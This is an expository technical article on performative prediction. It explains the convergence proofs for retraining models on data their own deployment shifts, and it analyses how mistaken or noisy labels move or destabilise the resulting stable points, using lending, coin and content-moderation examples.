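# Accurate-label assumptions in convergence proofs for models refit on shifted data

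## Retraining on shifted data and what the convergence theorems guarantee

Performative prediction is the area of machine-learning theory that studies models whose use changes the people or systems they score. A related problem is described by Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which holds that a measure stops measuring well once people treat it as a target. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) opens with this law and the familiar examples of schools that narrow their teaching to the test and hospitals that adjust care to raise a performance score. One natural response is to refit the measure to the new data after each shift.

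Convergence theorems seem to support this reply. They show that, under certain conditions, the retraining loop of deploying a model, letting the population respond, collecting new data and refitting eventually settles on a model that further retraining doesn't change. But the theorems assume that each round provides fresh, correct labels for the whole of the new population. In practice, labels come from sources that can make mistakes, such as a loan officer, a content moderator, a laboratory test or another model. How much of the reply still holds when the labels are wrong depends on where the proofs use this assumption, so this section starts with the proofs.

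### The framework, with a lender as the example

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) sets out the definitions that nearly all later work uses. For example, a lender might score loan applicants using a model with parameters θ. Each applicant is described by a pair z = (x, y), where x contains features such as income and number of open credit lines, and the outcome y is 1 if the applicant defaults and 0 otherwise. Once the model is in use, applicants adjust the features they think it rewards. The score can also change the outcome, since a high predicted risk brings a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The pairs the lender collects next therefore depend on θ.

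The distribution map D(θ) gives the distribution of pairs that results if the lender deploys θ. The lender does not know this map and learns about it only by deploying models. But the framework requires the map to stay fixed, so the same model must induce the same distribution whenever it is deployed.

Let ℓ(z; θ) be the loss, the penalty for the model's prediction on case z. The performative risk of a model is its expected loss on the data that its own deployment induces:

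PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], where Z has distribution D(θ).

Standard fitting methods do not minimize PR because the parameters affect both the predictions and the data. The performative optimum, θ_PO, is the model that minimizes PR. To find it directly, the lender would have to know how applicants would respond to models it has never tried.

Retraining asks for much less. In repeated risk minimization (RRM), the lender holds the latest data fixed and finds the best model for them:

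θ_{t+1} = G(θ_t) = the θ that minimizes E[ℓ(Z; θ)], where Z has distribution D(θ_t).

A stable point, θ_PS, is a model that this step returns unchanged, so G(θ_PS) = θ_PS. It is the best fit to the data it induces. A lender at a stable point has no reason to retrain, because no other model would do better on the applicants it now receives. Another model might still do better on the applicants the lender would receive if it used that model, but the lender has no data on them.

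### The contraction theorem

The central result of Perdomo and colleagues, their Theorem 3.5, has three conditions.

- The loss is γ-strongly convex in θ: it curves upward at least as steeply as a parabola with curvature γ.
- The loss is β-jointly smooth: its gradient with respect to θ changes by at most β for each unit of change in θ or in z.
- The distribution map is ε-sensitive: W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖ for any two models. W₁ is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance over which one must move probability mass to turn one distribution into the other.

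Under these conditions any two models come out of a round of retraining with

‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖ ≤ (εβ/γ) ‖θ − θ′‖.

If ε is below γ/β, the factor εβ/γ is below 1 and retraining is a contraction. There is then exactly one stable point, and RRM converges to it from any starting model. Each round multiplies the remaining distance by at most εβ/γ. With a factor of 0.5, seven rounds cut the distance to under a hundredth of its initial value; with 0.9, the same reduction can take 44 rounds. Khorsandi and colleagues later constructed a problem on which RRM does no better than this rate, so improving the bound requires additional assumptions.

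The proof compares two models that the lender might deploy, θ and θ′, and asks how far apart their refits can be.

1. The refit G(θ) has the lowest expected loss on the data from θ. Strong convexity means that the expected loss gets steeper with distance from its lowest point. At G(θ′), the slope of the expected loss on the data from θ is therefore at least γ‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖.
2. On the data from θ′, the point G(θ′) is itself the minimum, so the slope there is zero. (If the minimum lies on the edge of the allowed set, a slightly longer argument gives the same bound.) Any slope at G(θ′) on the data from θ must come from the difference between the two distributions. Turning one into the other takes an average movement of at most ε‖θ − θ′‖, and each unit of movement changes the gradient by at most β. The slope is therefore at most εβ‖θ − θ′‖.
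3. Together these give γ‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖ ≤ εβ‖θ − θ′‖, and dividing by γ gives the theorem's inequality.
4. Banach's fixed-point theorem finishes the job: a map that shrinks every distance by a fixed factor below 1 has one fixed point, and repeated application leads to it.

The ratio εβ/γ compares the effect of the induced shift, which moves the refits apart, with that of strong convexity, which brings them together. The label y is part of z, and the algebra treats it like any other coordinate of the data, so a label that changes with the model counts towards ε just as a manipulated feature does. This will matter once labels can be wrong.

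Perdomo and colleagues also showed that convergence can fail when any one of the conditions is dropped. If the strongly convex loss is replaced with the linear loss βyθ on the interval from −1 to 1, and the outcome is y = εθ, the refit alternates between 1 and −1 forever, however small ε is. A hinge-type loss, whose slope changes abruptly, produces a similar oscillation. If the population responds too strongly, the refits can diverge. With squared loss and y = 1 + εθ, each refit moves θ to 1 + εθ, so θ grows by one every round when ε = 1 and diverges from almost every starting point when ε is larger.

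An abrupt response is worse still because there may be no stable point. Suppose the outcome is 1 when θ is below one half and 0 otherwise. Squared-loss retraining then alternates between 0 and 1. Similar jumps can occur in practice. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) describes public schools that give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff; in Wisconsin data, the likelihood of graduating jumps at that cutoff. All these counterexamples are worst cases. They rule out a general guarantee without the condition, but many retraining loops that violate a condition may still converge.

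### A stable model need not be the best one

A biased coin, the smallest example in Perdomo and colleagues' paper, separates stability from optimality. A feature X takes the value +1 or −1, and the coin lands heads (Y = 1) with probability

P(Y = 1 | X) = 1/2 + μX + εθX.

The term μX is the part of the bias independent of the model, and εθX is the model's influence. The model predicts 1/2 + θX, and its owner fits θ by minimizing squared loss.

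Minimizing squared loss recovers the conditional probability, so after deploying θ the owner's best fit is μ + εθ. Setting this equal to θ gives the stable point μ/(1 − ε). The performative risk is 1/4 − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ², and minimizing it over θ gives the optimum μ/(1 − 2ε).

With μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.25, refitting repeatedly from θ = 0 gives 0.2, 0.25, 0.2625 and 0.2656, and the values converge to the stable point at 0.267. The optimum is at 0.4.

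| Model | θ | Predicted chance of heads at X = 1 | Actual chance once deployed | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit that ignores the feedback | 0.200 | 0.700 | 0.750 | 0.190 |
| Stable point | 0.267 | 0.767 | 0.767 | 0.179 |
| Performative optimum | 0.400 | 0.900 | 0.800 | 0.170 |

The stable model is calibrated, since it predicts heads with probability 0.767 and heads come up with that frequency. The optimal model overstates the chance of heads at X = 1 by ten percentage points, but it has lower loss because the overstatement makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict. An owner who deployed the optimal model and then retrained would get 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.3 and move back toward the stable point.

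The outcome of retraining can therefore be judged by two standards, and neither is obviously what someone worried about Goodhart's law wants. A model at a stable point is accurate about the world it has helped to make. A model at the performative optimum has the lowest loss any model can achieve, perhaps partly because it makes people more predictable. Neither standard measures whether borrowers end up better off. A lender whose high interest rates cause the defaults it predicted can stay at a stable point indefinitely.

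The distance between stable points and optima depends on the problem. If the loss changes by at most L_z per unit change in z, Perdomo and colleagues prove that every stable point lies within 2L_zε/γ of every optimum, so they are close when feedback is weak. *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity* (Kabra and Patel, 2024) studies a one-dimensional squared-loss problem where that condition fails if the data are unbounded. In its example, each unit of θ moves the mean of the data by μ and the standard deviation by σ. Retraining converges whenever μ is between −1 and 1, whatever σ is, because each refit depends only on the mean. But the loss at the stable point exceeds the optimal loss by a proportion σ²/(1 − μ)², so it is twice the optimal loss when σ equals 1 − μ.

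RRM is also an idealization, since no lender observes the whole distribution. For finite samples, Perdomo and colleagues show that the loop reaches a small neighbourhood of the stable point and stays there if ε is below γ/(2β) and each round's sample is large enough. The required sample size grows exponentially with the dimension of the data. With a fixed number N of cases per round, Kabra and Patel find that even a simple shift in the mean leaves a residual squared error proportional to 1/N, which further rounds do not remove. Increasing the sample size from round to round, or adding a growing penalty on large changes to the model, eliminates this error.

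### Applicants who game the score

The setting closest to Goodhart's law is strategic classification, in which people change their features to get a better decision. *Strategic Classification* (2015), by Moritz Hardt and three co-authors, gave it its standard form as a game between two players. Jury publishes a classifier, and Contestant sees it and alters features, with a penalty that depends on how far they move. Jury wants its decisions on the altered features to match those of a "target classifier" h, which gives the true class of each unaltered case. When Jury has to learn from data, it can ask for labelled examples of the form (x, h(x)), which are correct by construction because h supplies the labels.

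Perdomo and colleagues recast this game as a distribution map. They generate a case from D(θ) by drawing a pair (x, y) from the population as it was before any model was deployed, replacing x with the features that maximize the person's gain minus the cost of changing, and keeping y. The institution's best strategy, known in game theory as the Stackelberg equilibrium, is then the performative optimum. Theorem 3.5 applies directly and gave the first conditions under which plain retraining provably overcomes strategic behaviour. If the loss is also Lipschitz (its rate of change is bounded), the stable classifier's loss is close to the equilibrium's.

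They tested this in a credit-scoring simulation built from a public Kaggle dataset, using 18,357 applicants, 45% of whom had defaulted. The lender fits a logistic regression with a penalty that makes the loss strongly convex. Applicants can alter three of their ten features: how many credit lines they have open, how much of that credit they use, and how many property loans they hold. Each applicant weighs a lower score against a cost of ‖x′ − x‖²/(2ε) for moving from x to x′, and so shifts the alterable features from x_S to x_S − εθ_S. The constant ε in the cost function is therefore also the sensitivity of the distribution map, and it is larger when features are easier to change.

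Retraining converged within a few rounds when ε was small and failed to converge when ε was large. The penalty sets γ at about 0.054 and β is at least 2, so the theorem guarantees convergence only for ε below about 0.027. Of the values tested, only ε = 0.01 is below that limit.

Retraining works in this simulation of gaming because applicants' strategic changes alter x but leave y as it was, which is the convention in the literature. The lender receives every applicant's altered features and true default record, including those of applicants whom a real lender would have rejected and never observed. When everyone shifts by −εθ_S, every score falls by ε‖θ_S‖², but nobody becomes a better borrower. The deployed model then understates the risk of default, and the lender can discover this only because the new data still contain the real defaults.

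### Weaker conditions, same labels

Later work has relaxed most of the other conditions. Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023), in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, assume that the data respond to the model's predictions instead of its parameters. The loss then needs to be strongly convex only in the predictions, as squared loss is even when a neural network makes them. However, they need a stricter measure of how far the distribution moves. Li and Wai (2024), in *Stochastic Optimization Schemes for Performative Prediction with Nonconvex Loss*, require no convexity, but they prove only that gradient-based retraining reaches a point where the average gradient on the induced data is nearly zero, with a bias that grows with the sensitivity. Khorsandi and colleagues, working in a setting close to that of Mofakhami and colleagues, prove that fitting to the average of the last two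 rounds' data raises the limit on the contraction factor from 1 to about 1.155. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) covers populations that also shift for reasons unrelated to the model. If those reasons have weight α, the contraction factor falls to (1 − α)εβ/γ, but the stable point may move from round to round.

Two 2026 papers by Farina and Perdomo go further and allow strong feedback. In the first, the model's owner picks at random among several models at each use. Any standard online learning algorithm with vanishing regret then yields a stable mixture, meaning that no single model would have had noticeably lower loss on the data the mixture induces. This holds for any distribution map, including abrupt ones, whereas finding a single stable model can be computationally intractable once εβ/γ exceeds 1. The follow-up, *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*,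 sharply reduces the number of deployments and shows that when εβ/γ is at most 1, the average of the mixture's parameters is itself a stable model.

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, instead assumes that the expected outcome is a·f*(x) + b·h(x), where h is the deployed model and f* is a "stable signal" that the model does not affect, such as the quality of a video. With a large enough penalty on the size of the predictions, retraining converges to a multiple of f* even when b is far larger than a. For example, if clicks depend 90% on display ranking and 10% on quality, retraining with this penalty eventually ranks videos by quality, although the absolute scores are wrong.

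None of these results involves label errors. The learner in Farina and Perdomo's papers observes cases from D(θ) with their outcomes. Hardt's example fits a model to the time visitors actually spend watching. Mofakhami and colleagues run a credit experiment in which rejected applicants swap their alterable features for those of another applicant but keep their own true label, and they interpret the result as the network learning to rely less on features people can change. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) names strong convexity, joint smoothness and limited sensitivity as the assumptions without which RRM has no guarantee. Correct labels are not on that list because the framework already defines y as the outcome.

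## What the proofs still show when the labels are wrong

Dong and Ratliff come close to stating the assumption of correct labels in *Which Echo Chamber?*. In their model of hiring, a company judges applicants on "observable productivity", which is true productive capacity plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.8. The company "can observe y after the fact", where y is the true capacity, so the labels are exact even though the features are noisy. A real company would probably have a manager's rating instead of y, and the convergence theorem would apply equally well to those ratings.

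### Recorded labels in place of true ones

Let D_rec(θ) be the distribution of features and recorded labels that results from deploying θ. For the lender, it holds each applicant's features and whatever the files give as the outcome, so it may count a borrower who paid two months late as a defaulter. The lender has no access to D(θ). What it actually computes in each round is

G_rec(θ_t) = the θ that minimizes E[ℓ(Z; θ)], where Z has distribution D_rec(θ_t).

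The contraction proof still holds when D_rec replaces D. Strong convexity holds for the loss at every data point, so the expected loss is strongly convex under any distribution of points. Joint smoothness limits how much the gradient changes when a point moves, whether or not its label is right. Sensitivity bounds the difference between the distributions that two models induce, and this bound does not involve the true labels. If D_rec has sensitivity ε_rec and ε_rec·β/γ is below 1, retraining therefore converges to a unique model θ_rec, the stable point of the recorded labels, and each round multiplies the remaining distance to it by at most ε_rec·β/γ.

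Later theorems apply to D_rec in the same way. Farina and Perdomo place no condition on the distribution map, so their guarantee of a stable mixture holds for D_rec too. Their proof sums the losses on the cases the learner has received, using whatever labels came with them.

At θ_rec, the owner cannot tell from the recorded data that the labels are wrong. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) describes a simple test for stability: collect data under the current model, find the best fit to them, and check whether it beats the current model. At a stable point, the data "do not refute the optimality of the model", and the paper compares such points to echo chambers. θ_rec passes this test on the recorded labels, and it will pass again on a held-out sample if the same evaluator labelled it.

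### How far an error can move the stable point

Suppose that, for every deployed model, the true and recorded distributions differ by at most δ in earth mover's distance. With yes/no labels and correct features, δ is at most the share of wrong labels, because flipping a label between 0 and 1 moves a case by one unit. Suppose also that the true map D satisfies the conditions of the contraction theorem, with εβ/γ below 1. We can then bound the distance between θ_rec and the true stable point θ_PS in three steps.

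1. Fix a deployed model θ. The contraction proof compared the refits on two distributions at most ε‖θ − θ′‖ apart. Here the two distributions are D(θ) and D_rec(θ), which are at most δ apart, so the same comparison of slopes gives ‖G_rec(θ) − G(θ)‖ ≤ βδ/γ. This is the most that wrong labels can change one refit.
2. Each stable point is its own refit, so θ_rec = G_rec(θ_rec) and θ_PS = G(θ_PS). Going from one to the other by way of G(θ_rec), the model that correct labels would give after deploying θ_rec, yields ‖θ_rec − θ_PS‖ ≤ ‖G_rec(θ_rec) − G(θ_rec)‖ + ‖G(θ_rec) − G(θ_PS)‖. Step 1 limits the first term to βδ/γ, and the contraction theorem limits the other to (εβ/γ)‖θ_rec − θ_PS‖.
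3. Collecting the terms in ‖θ_rec − θ_PS‖ gives

‖θ_rec − θ_PS‖ ≤ βδ/(γ − εβ).

Stronger feedback magnifies the labeling error because people respond to the flawed model. Wrong labels move the first refit by up to βδ/γ. When the owner deploys that model, people's reactions shift the true distribution too. The next refit contains the original error plus a fraction εβ/γ of the previous displacement. Over repeated refits, the total displacement can reach βδ/γ multiplied by 1/(1 − εβ/γ). The stable point can therefore move twice as far as the first refit when εβ/γ is 0.5, and ten times as far when it is 0.9.

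*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves a closely related result for a lender who sees outcomes only for accepted applicants and uses worst-case estimates for the rest. If κ is the largest distance between one of the lender's updates and the update that full labels would give, the models end up within κ/(1 − εβ/γ) of the true stable point. The proof doesn't depend on why the updates differ, so setting κ = βδ/γ gives the bound above. It also doesn't require the lender's models to converge, and they may keep moving within that distance of the stable point.

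The bound can't be improved without further assumptions. In the squared-loss example by Perdomo and colleagues with y = 1 + εθ, β equals γ. An evaluator who records every outcome 0.05 too high moves the stable point from 1/(1 − ε) to 1.05/(1 − ε). The difference, 0.05/(1 − ε), equals the bound. With ε = 0.9, the stable point moves from 10 to 10.5.

The bound is still a worst case, and the actual displacement may be much smaller. The constants β and γ describe the least favourable data point and direction, but some errors cancel in the fit or take a form that the model can't represent. The displacement also depends on the direction of the feedback. A forecast of light traffic, for example, tends to prove wrong because drivers crowd onto that route. In the example just given, feedback of this kind with ε = −0.25 would reduce the displacement from 0.05 to 0.04, but the bound uses only the size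 of ε and allows 0.067.

The bound is not very reassuring for the credit simulation in the previous section. With γ at about 0.054, β taken as 2 and ε at 0.01, wrong labels for 1% of applicants could move one refit by up to 0.37 and the stable point by up to 0.58. The parameters apply to features that Perdomo and colleagues scaled to unit variance, so a change of that size could matter. The bound doesn't show whether any realistic pattern of errors would cause such a change.

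All of this requires εβ/γ to be below 1. When there are several stable outcomes, a small or temporary error may decide which one the loop reaches. In Dong and Ratliff's hiring model, a group's share of applicants shrinks whenever it makes up less than 30% of those hired. They ran the model from two initial classifiers, one favouring the group and one disfavouring it. After 300 rounds both classifiers ignored group membership, but few members of the group still applied in the run that began with the unfavourable classifier. A manager who underrated the group's work for the first few rounds could produce such a start. Accurate ratings afterwards would make the classifier fair but would not bring the applicants back.

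### The coin with a mistaken evaluator

Perdomo and colleagues' biased coin gives a numerical example. Their version has no label errors, and the extension below is not from their paper. As before, the true chance of heads is 1/2 + μX + εθX with μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.25, and accurate labels lead to a stable point at μ/(1 − ε) = 0.267.

Now let the evaluator make a systematic error: at X = +1 the records show heads five percentage points too often, and at X = −1 five points too rarely. The recorded chance of heads is then

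1/2 + (μ + b)X + εθX, with b = 0.05.

The best fit after deploying θ is μ + b + εθ, and the stable point is (μ + b)/(1 − ε) = 0.333. Starting from θ = 0, retraining gives 0.25, 0.3125, 0.328 and 0.332. It converges at the same rate as with accurate labels, because b does not affect the contraction factor.

An evaluator might instead make random errors, flipping each label with probability 0.1, independently of everything else. The flips pull every recorded frequency towards one half, so the recorded chance of heads is 1/2 + 0.8(μ + εθ)X. Each refit maps θ to 0.16 + 0.2θ, and the stable point is 0.2. The contraction factor falls from 0.25 to 0.2, so the loop settles slightly faster with the worse labels.

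| Evaluator | Stable point | Predicted and recorded chance of heads at X = +1 | True chance | Loss on recorded labels | Loss on true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.267 | 0.767 | 0.767 | 0.179 | 0.179 |
| Systematic error, b = 0.05 | 0.333 | 0.833 | 0.783 | 0.139 | 0.172 |
| Flips at rate 0.1 | 0.200 | 0.700 | 0.750 | 0.210 | 0.190 |

The systematic error moves the stable point by 0.067, but the model overstates the chance of heads at X = +1 by only 0.05. The two numbers differ because deploying 0.333 instead of 0.267 makes the coin more lopsided and raises the true chance of heads from 0.767 to 0.783. An audit of the deployed model with accurate labels would find the gap of 0.05 but miss this increase of 0.017. Under positive feedback, then, miscalibration understates how far the label error has moved the stable point. To get back to about 0.267, the owner would need correct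 labels for several rounds, with refits of 0.283, 0.271 and 0.268.

The losses are a poor guide to the damage. The biased evaluator gives the owner the lowest recorded loss of the three, 0.139, but the true loss is 0.172. That is still below the 0.179 that accurate labels lead to, because this particular error happens to push the model towards the performative optimum at 0.4. An error of the same size in the opposite direction would move the stable point to 0.2 and raise the true loss to 0.190.

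Aiming for the optimum instead of a stable point does not help either. With b = 0.05, an owner who minimizes performative risk on recorded labels chooses θ = 0.5, where the true loss is 0.175 instead of the achievable 0.170. *Distributionally Robust Performative Prediction* (Xue and Sun, 2024) bounds this kind of excess loss for an owner who optimizes against an assumed distribution map that differs from the true one. The paper is concerned with mistakes about how people respond, but D_rec can serve as the assumed map. If the loss never exceeds B, the excess is at most √2·B·√K, where K is the largest Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how poorly one distribution stands in for another) between the true and assumed distributions over all models. For the coin with θ limited to between 0 and 0.5, the bound is about 0.144. The actual excess is 0.005, so the bound holds but is very loose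 here.

### Why more data does not help

The finite-sample theorem of Perdomo and colleagues requires large samples, but these do not reduce the error from wrong labels. The proof splits the distance between the latest sample and the distribution at the stable point into two parts: the distance from the sample to the distribution that produced it, and the distance between the distributions that the current and stable models induce. The first part shrinks as the sample grows. Wrong labels add a third part, the distance between the recorded and true distributions, which can be as large as δ whatever the sample size.

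In the coin example with b = 0.05, 100 tosses per round give each refit a standard error of about 0.037, so the displacement of 0.067 could be mistaken for noise. With 10,000 tosses the standard error falls to about 0.004, and the owner has a very precise estimate of the wrong stable point. The same happens with flipped labels. Although each flip is random, a larger sample only estimates the shrunken frequencies more accurately.

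Farina and Perdomo remove the exponential sample requirement for an owner who refits on all cases collected so far and then picks at random among the resulting models. With one new case in each of T rounds, the expected gap to the best fixed model is at most (G²/2γ)(log T + 1)/T, where G is an upper bound on the size of the gradient. This is a large improvement, but it still applies to the loss on recorded labels, even when those labels are wrong.

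*Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) deals with uncertainty about the stable point. An estimation error in one round affects the next deployment, and so the next dataset, which means an interval based on the latest round alone can be too narrow. For the coin, the correction widens the interval by about 3%. With 10,000 tosses per round, a 95% interval would run from roughly 0.326 to 0.341. It would cover the recorded stable point, as intended, but the true one, 0.267, would be far outside it.

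### A changed population or a mistaken evaluator

Suppose the coin's owner has settled at 0.267 with accurate labels, and the recorded frequency of heads at X = +1 then rises from 0.767 to 0.817. The coin may have changed, with μ going from 0.2 to 0.25, or the evaluator may have started recording heads five percentage points too often. Retraining moves the model to 0.333 in both cases, but this is the right response only if the coin changed.

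Deploying other models doesn't settle the question either, because in every row below the recorded chance of heads at X = +1 is 0.75 + 0.25θ, whatever θ the owner deploys.

| True μ | True feedback ε | Evaluator's error at X = +1 | True stable point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | None | 0.333 |
| 0.20 | 0.25 | Adds 0.05 | 0.267 |
| 0.25 | 0.15 | Adds 0.10θ, leaning towards the model | 0.294 |

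If the errors at X = −1 mirror those at X = +1, the recorded data have the same distribution in every row, for every model and every sequence of models, so no statistical method can use those data to tell the rows apart.

This limits a method that Hardt proposes for learning the feedback strength from three consecutive models. When the feedback and the model-independent part of the outcome (the stable signal) are both constant, the ratio of successive changes gives the feedback, and subtraction then gives the stable signal. For the coin, the models 0, 0.25 and 0.3125 give a feedback of 0.0625/0.25 = 0.25 and a stable signal of 0.25. Both numbers are correct for the recorded labels. But if the second row is true, the stable signal includes the evaluator's 0.05, and if the third row is true, the feedback includes the evaluator's 0.10. By Hardt's theorem, retraining finds whatever is stable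 in the target, whether that is the quality of a video or an evaluator's constant prejudice.

Statisticians know this problem from data that no model influences. *Convex and Non-convex Approaches for Statistical Inference with Class-Conditional Noisy Labels* (2019) points out that different combinations of a true average and an error rate produce the same observed average. The error rates can be estimated by assuming a particular formula for the true relationship, but small departures from that formula can change the estimates a great deal. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) makes the evaluator's task easier by assuming that errors depend only on the true class and not on the features. Even then, the error rates and the true distributions remain undetermined without further structural assumptions.

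The missing information has to come from another source. The 2019 paper's main application is to experiments that measure the effects of many mutations at once, for which earlier experiments had established the error rates. Repeated labelling can also supply the information. *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* (2023) finds that with C classes, each case needs at least 2C − 1 noisy labels. That means at least three for a yes/no outcome, but most retraining loops collect only one.

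Evaluators also change over time, which makes their errors look even more like a shift in the population. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) uses data from people who each labelled 200 images in sequence. The accuracy of 18 annotators fell by more than ten percentage points from the first half to the second. One was nearly perfect for about 120 images and then deteriorated sharply. The decline is visible because the images already had reference labels. In a retraining loop without such labels, it would appear as a change in the data, which retraining is supposed to follow. Hardt's three-model method would fail here too, since he shows that it can't isolate the feedback when the signal or the feedback drifts.

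### Evaluators who keep the loop from settling

So far D_rec has met the conditions for convergence, but it may not if the evaluator's errors depend on the deployed model, even when the true population meets them easily. For example, if the true outcome is y = 1 + 0.6θ and the loss is squared, refitting on correct labels converges to a stable point at θ = 2.5. If the evaluator adds an error of 0.5θ, the recorded outcome becomes 1 + 1.1θ, so D_rec has a sensitivity of 1.1 and θ grows without limit as the model is refit.

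Label errors needn't be large to prevent convergence if they change abruptly with the prediction. A hypothetical platform predicts what share of posts in some category break its rules. The true share is always one half, and people don't change what they post in response to the model. When the prediction is below 0.4, reviewers check the posts carefully and find every violation. When it is 0.4 or higher, the platform hides the posts anyway, so reviewers skim them and find only half of the violations. The recorded share is therefore 0.5 after a low prediction and 0.25 after a high one. If each refit predicts the last recorded share, the predictions alternate between 0.5 and 0.25 forever, even though the true sensitivity is zero.

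The displacement bound still holds in this example. The recorded share is never more than 0.25 from the truth, β equals γ, and there is no true feedback, so the predictions stay within 0.25 of one half. The bound didn't rule out divergence in the previous example because the error there grew with θ, so no fixed δ could cover it. The platform could also stop the cycle by refitting on all past data, as Farina and Perdomo suggest. Its predictions would then settle near 0.4, a value that comes from the reviewers' cutoff and doesn't depend on the posts.

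## Random errors, systematic errors and what the model can represent

The displacement bound in the previous section depends only on how many labels are wrong, not on which ones. But models fit to labels from two evaluators with the same error rate can be very different. The difference is easiest to see in a single refit, before anyone has responded to the new model.

### What flipped labels do to the recorded probability

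Let η(x) be the true probability that an applicant with features x defaults. The evaluator records a fraction ρ₊ of true defaulters as having repaid, and a fraction ρ₋ of those who repaid as defaulters. A recorded default can arise in two ways. Either the applicant defaults and the evaluator gets it right, which has probability (1 − ρ₊)η(x), or the applicant repays and the evaluator gets it wrong, which has probability ρ₋(1 − η(x)). Adding these gives the recorded probability:

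η_rec(x) = (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)η(x) + ρ₋.

A sufficiently flexible model with enough data learns η_rec instead of η. The table shows the effect on a lender who rejects anyone who scores above 1/2.

| Flip rates | True chance of default | Recorded chance | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal: ρ₊ = ρ₋ = 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.74 | Reject, correctly |
| Equal: ρ₊ = ρ₋ = 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.44 | Accept, correctly |
| Unequal: ρ₊ = 0.4, ρ₋ = 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.45 | Accept, wrongly |
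| Varying, group A: ρ₊ = 0.3, ρ₋ = 0 | 0.60 | 0.42 | Accept, wrongly |
| Varying, group B: ρ₊ = 0, ρ₋ = 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.56 | Reject, wrongly |

Equal error rates below one half compress the scores towards 1/2 but leave every score on the correct side of it. With rates of 0.2, all scores fall between 0.2 and 0.8. A lender's decisions are therefore unaffected only if its cutoff is 1/2. A lender that rejects above 0.3 would turn away an applicant whose true risk is 0.2, because the recorded risk is 0.32.

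Unequal error rates move the threshold. In the table's example, a recorded chance of 1/2 corresponds to a true chance of (0.5 − 0.1)/0.5 = 0.8, so the lender accepts people whose true chance of default is as high as 0.8. The ranking of applicants is still correct, and a lender who knew the rates could fix every decision by lowering the cutoff to 0.35.

No single cutoff helps when the rates differ between groups. Group B is safer but gets the higher score. This error is systematic because it recurs for the same kind of applicant, and the model learns it as if it were a fact about them.

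### What the classical theorems guarantee

Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, give the example of a customs official who learns to recognize smugglers from past inspections, some of which missed a hidden stash. The official chooses from a finite list of rules, one of which is correct. Each inspection result is wrong with the same probability ρ, which is below one half, and the errors are independent of everything else. Angluin and Laird proved that the official only has to pick the rule that disagrees with the fewest results.

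The argument is short. Suppose a rule misjudges a share d of travellers. It disagrees with a recorded result when the rule is wrong and the record is right, or the other way round, so its rate of disagreement is

d(1 − ρ) + (1 − d)ρ = ρ + d(1 − 2ρ).

The rate of disagreement with the records is lowest for the correct rule, where d = 0. With ρ = 0.3, a rule that misjudges 10% of travellers disagrees with 34% of the records, compared with 30% for the correct rule. With ρ = 0.45, the gap is only one percentage point, and the official needs roughly 16 times as many inspections to detect it.

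The result depends on the errors being independent. Angluin and Laird contrast independent errors with malicious ones, where an adversary chooses which examples to corrupt. Kearns and Li had shown that, for a very wide class of rules, no algorithm can succeed under malicious errors once the error rate is as high as the inaccuracy allowed in the learned rule.

Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, let the two flip rates differ and offered two corrections for a learner who knows them. One weights the two kinds of mistake differently, which has the same effect as moving the cutoff to (1 − ρ₊ + ρ₋)/2, or 0.35 in the example above. The other changes the loss. If ℓ(1) and ℓ(0) are the losses of a prediction when the true label is 1 or 0, the learner charges

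[(1 − ρ₋)ℓ(1) − ρ₊ℓ(0)] / (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)

for a recorded 1, and the mirror image for a recorded 0. Averaged over the possible flips, this equals the loss on the true label. The division amplifies sampling noise, so the learner needs more data as the rates rise. On a synthetic dataset with 40% of labels corrupted, the methods still classified more than 88% of cases correctly.

Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, allowed the flip rates to vary with x. If the two kinds of error are equally likely at each x, with probability always below one half, the threshold of 1/2 remains correct everywhere. A classifier's excess error on true labels is then at most its excess error on recorded labels divided by 1 − 2ρ_max, where ρ_max is the highest flip rate. But no other threshold is guaranteed to remain correct, and the ranking can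 change. An applicant with a true risk of 0.9 and a flip rate of 0.4 gets a recorded risk of 0.58, below the 0.68 of an applicant with a true risk of 0.7 and a flip rate of 0.05. Menon and colleagues show that the ranking is preserved if, roughly, the evaluator errs most often on cases whose true risk is closest to 1/2. That seems a reasonable description of careful human annotators, who err mostly on hard cases, but not of prejudiced ones.

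These guarantees also require a model that can fit any pattern of probabilities. Menon and colleagues cite a result by Long and Servedio that with linear models and a common family of convex losses, random label flips can produce a classifier little better than guessing, even when both classes have the same flip rate ρ. Squared loss avoids this problem. If the labels are coded as +1 and −1, equal flip rates multiply every expected label by 1 − 2ρ, so a linear least-squares fit shrinks by the same factor and keeps its sign.

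### Why a safe error can become unsafe in a loop

All of these theorems assume a fixed population. The guarantee for equal flips extends to a retraining loop if people respond only to accept-or-reject decisions made at a threshold of 1/2. Those decisions are the same as with correct labels, so the next population is the same, and so are the next decisions.

However, people often respond to the score itself, for example because it sets their interest rate. Compressed scores then change the population. In the coin example, flipping labels at rate 0.1 lowered the true chance of heads at X = +1 from 0.767 to 0.750. A decision made at a threshold of 1/2 was still correct there. This must be true whenever a group's outcome depends only on its own score and changes by less than the score does, because equal flip rates then can't move the stable score across 1/2.

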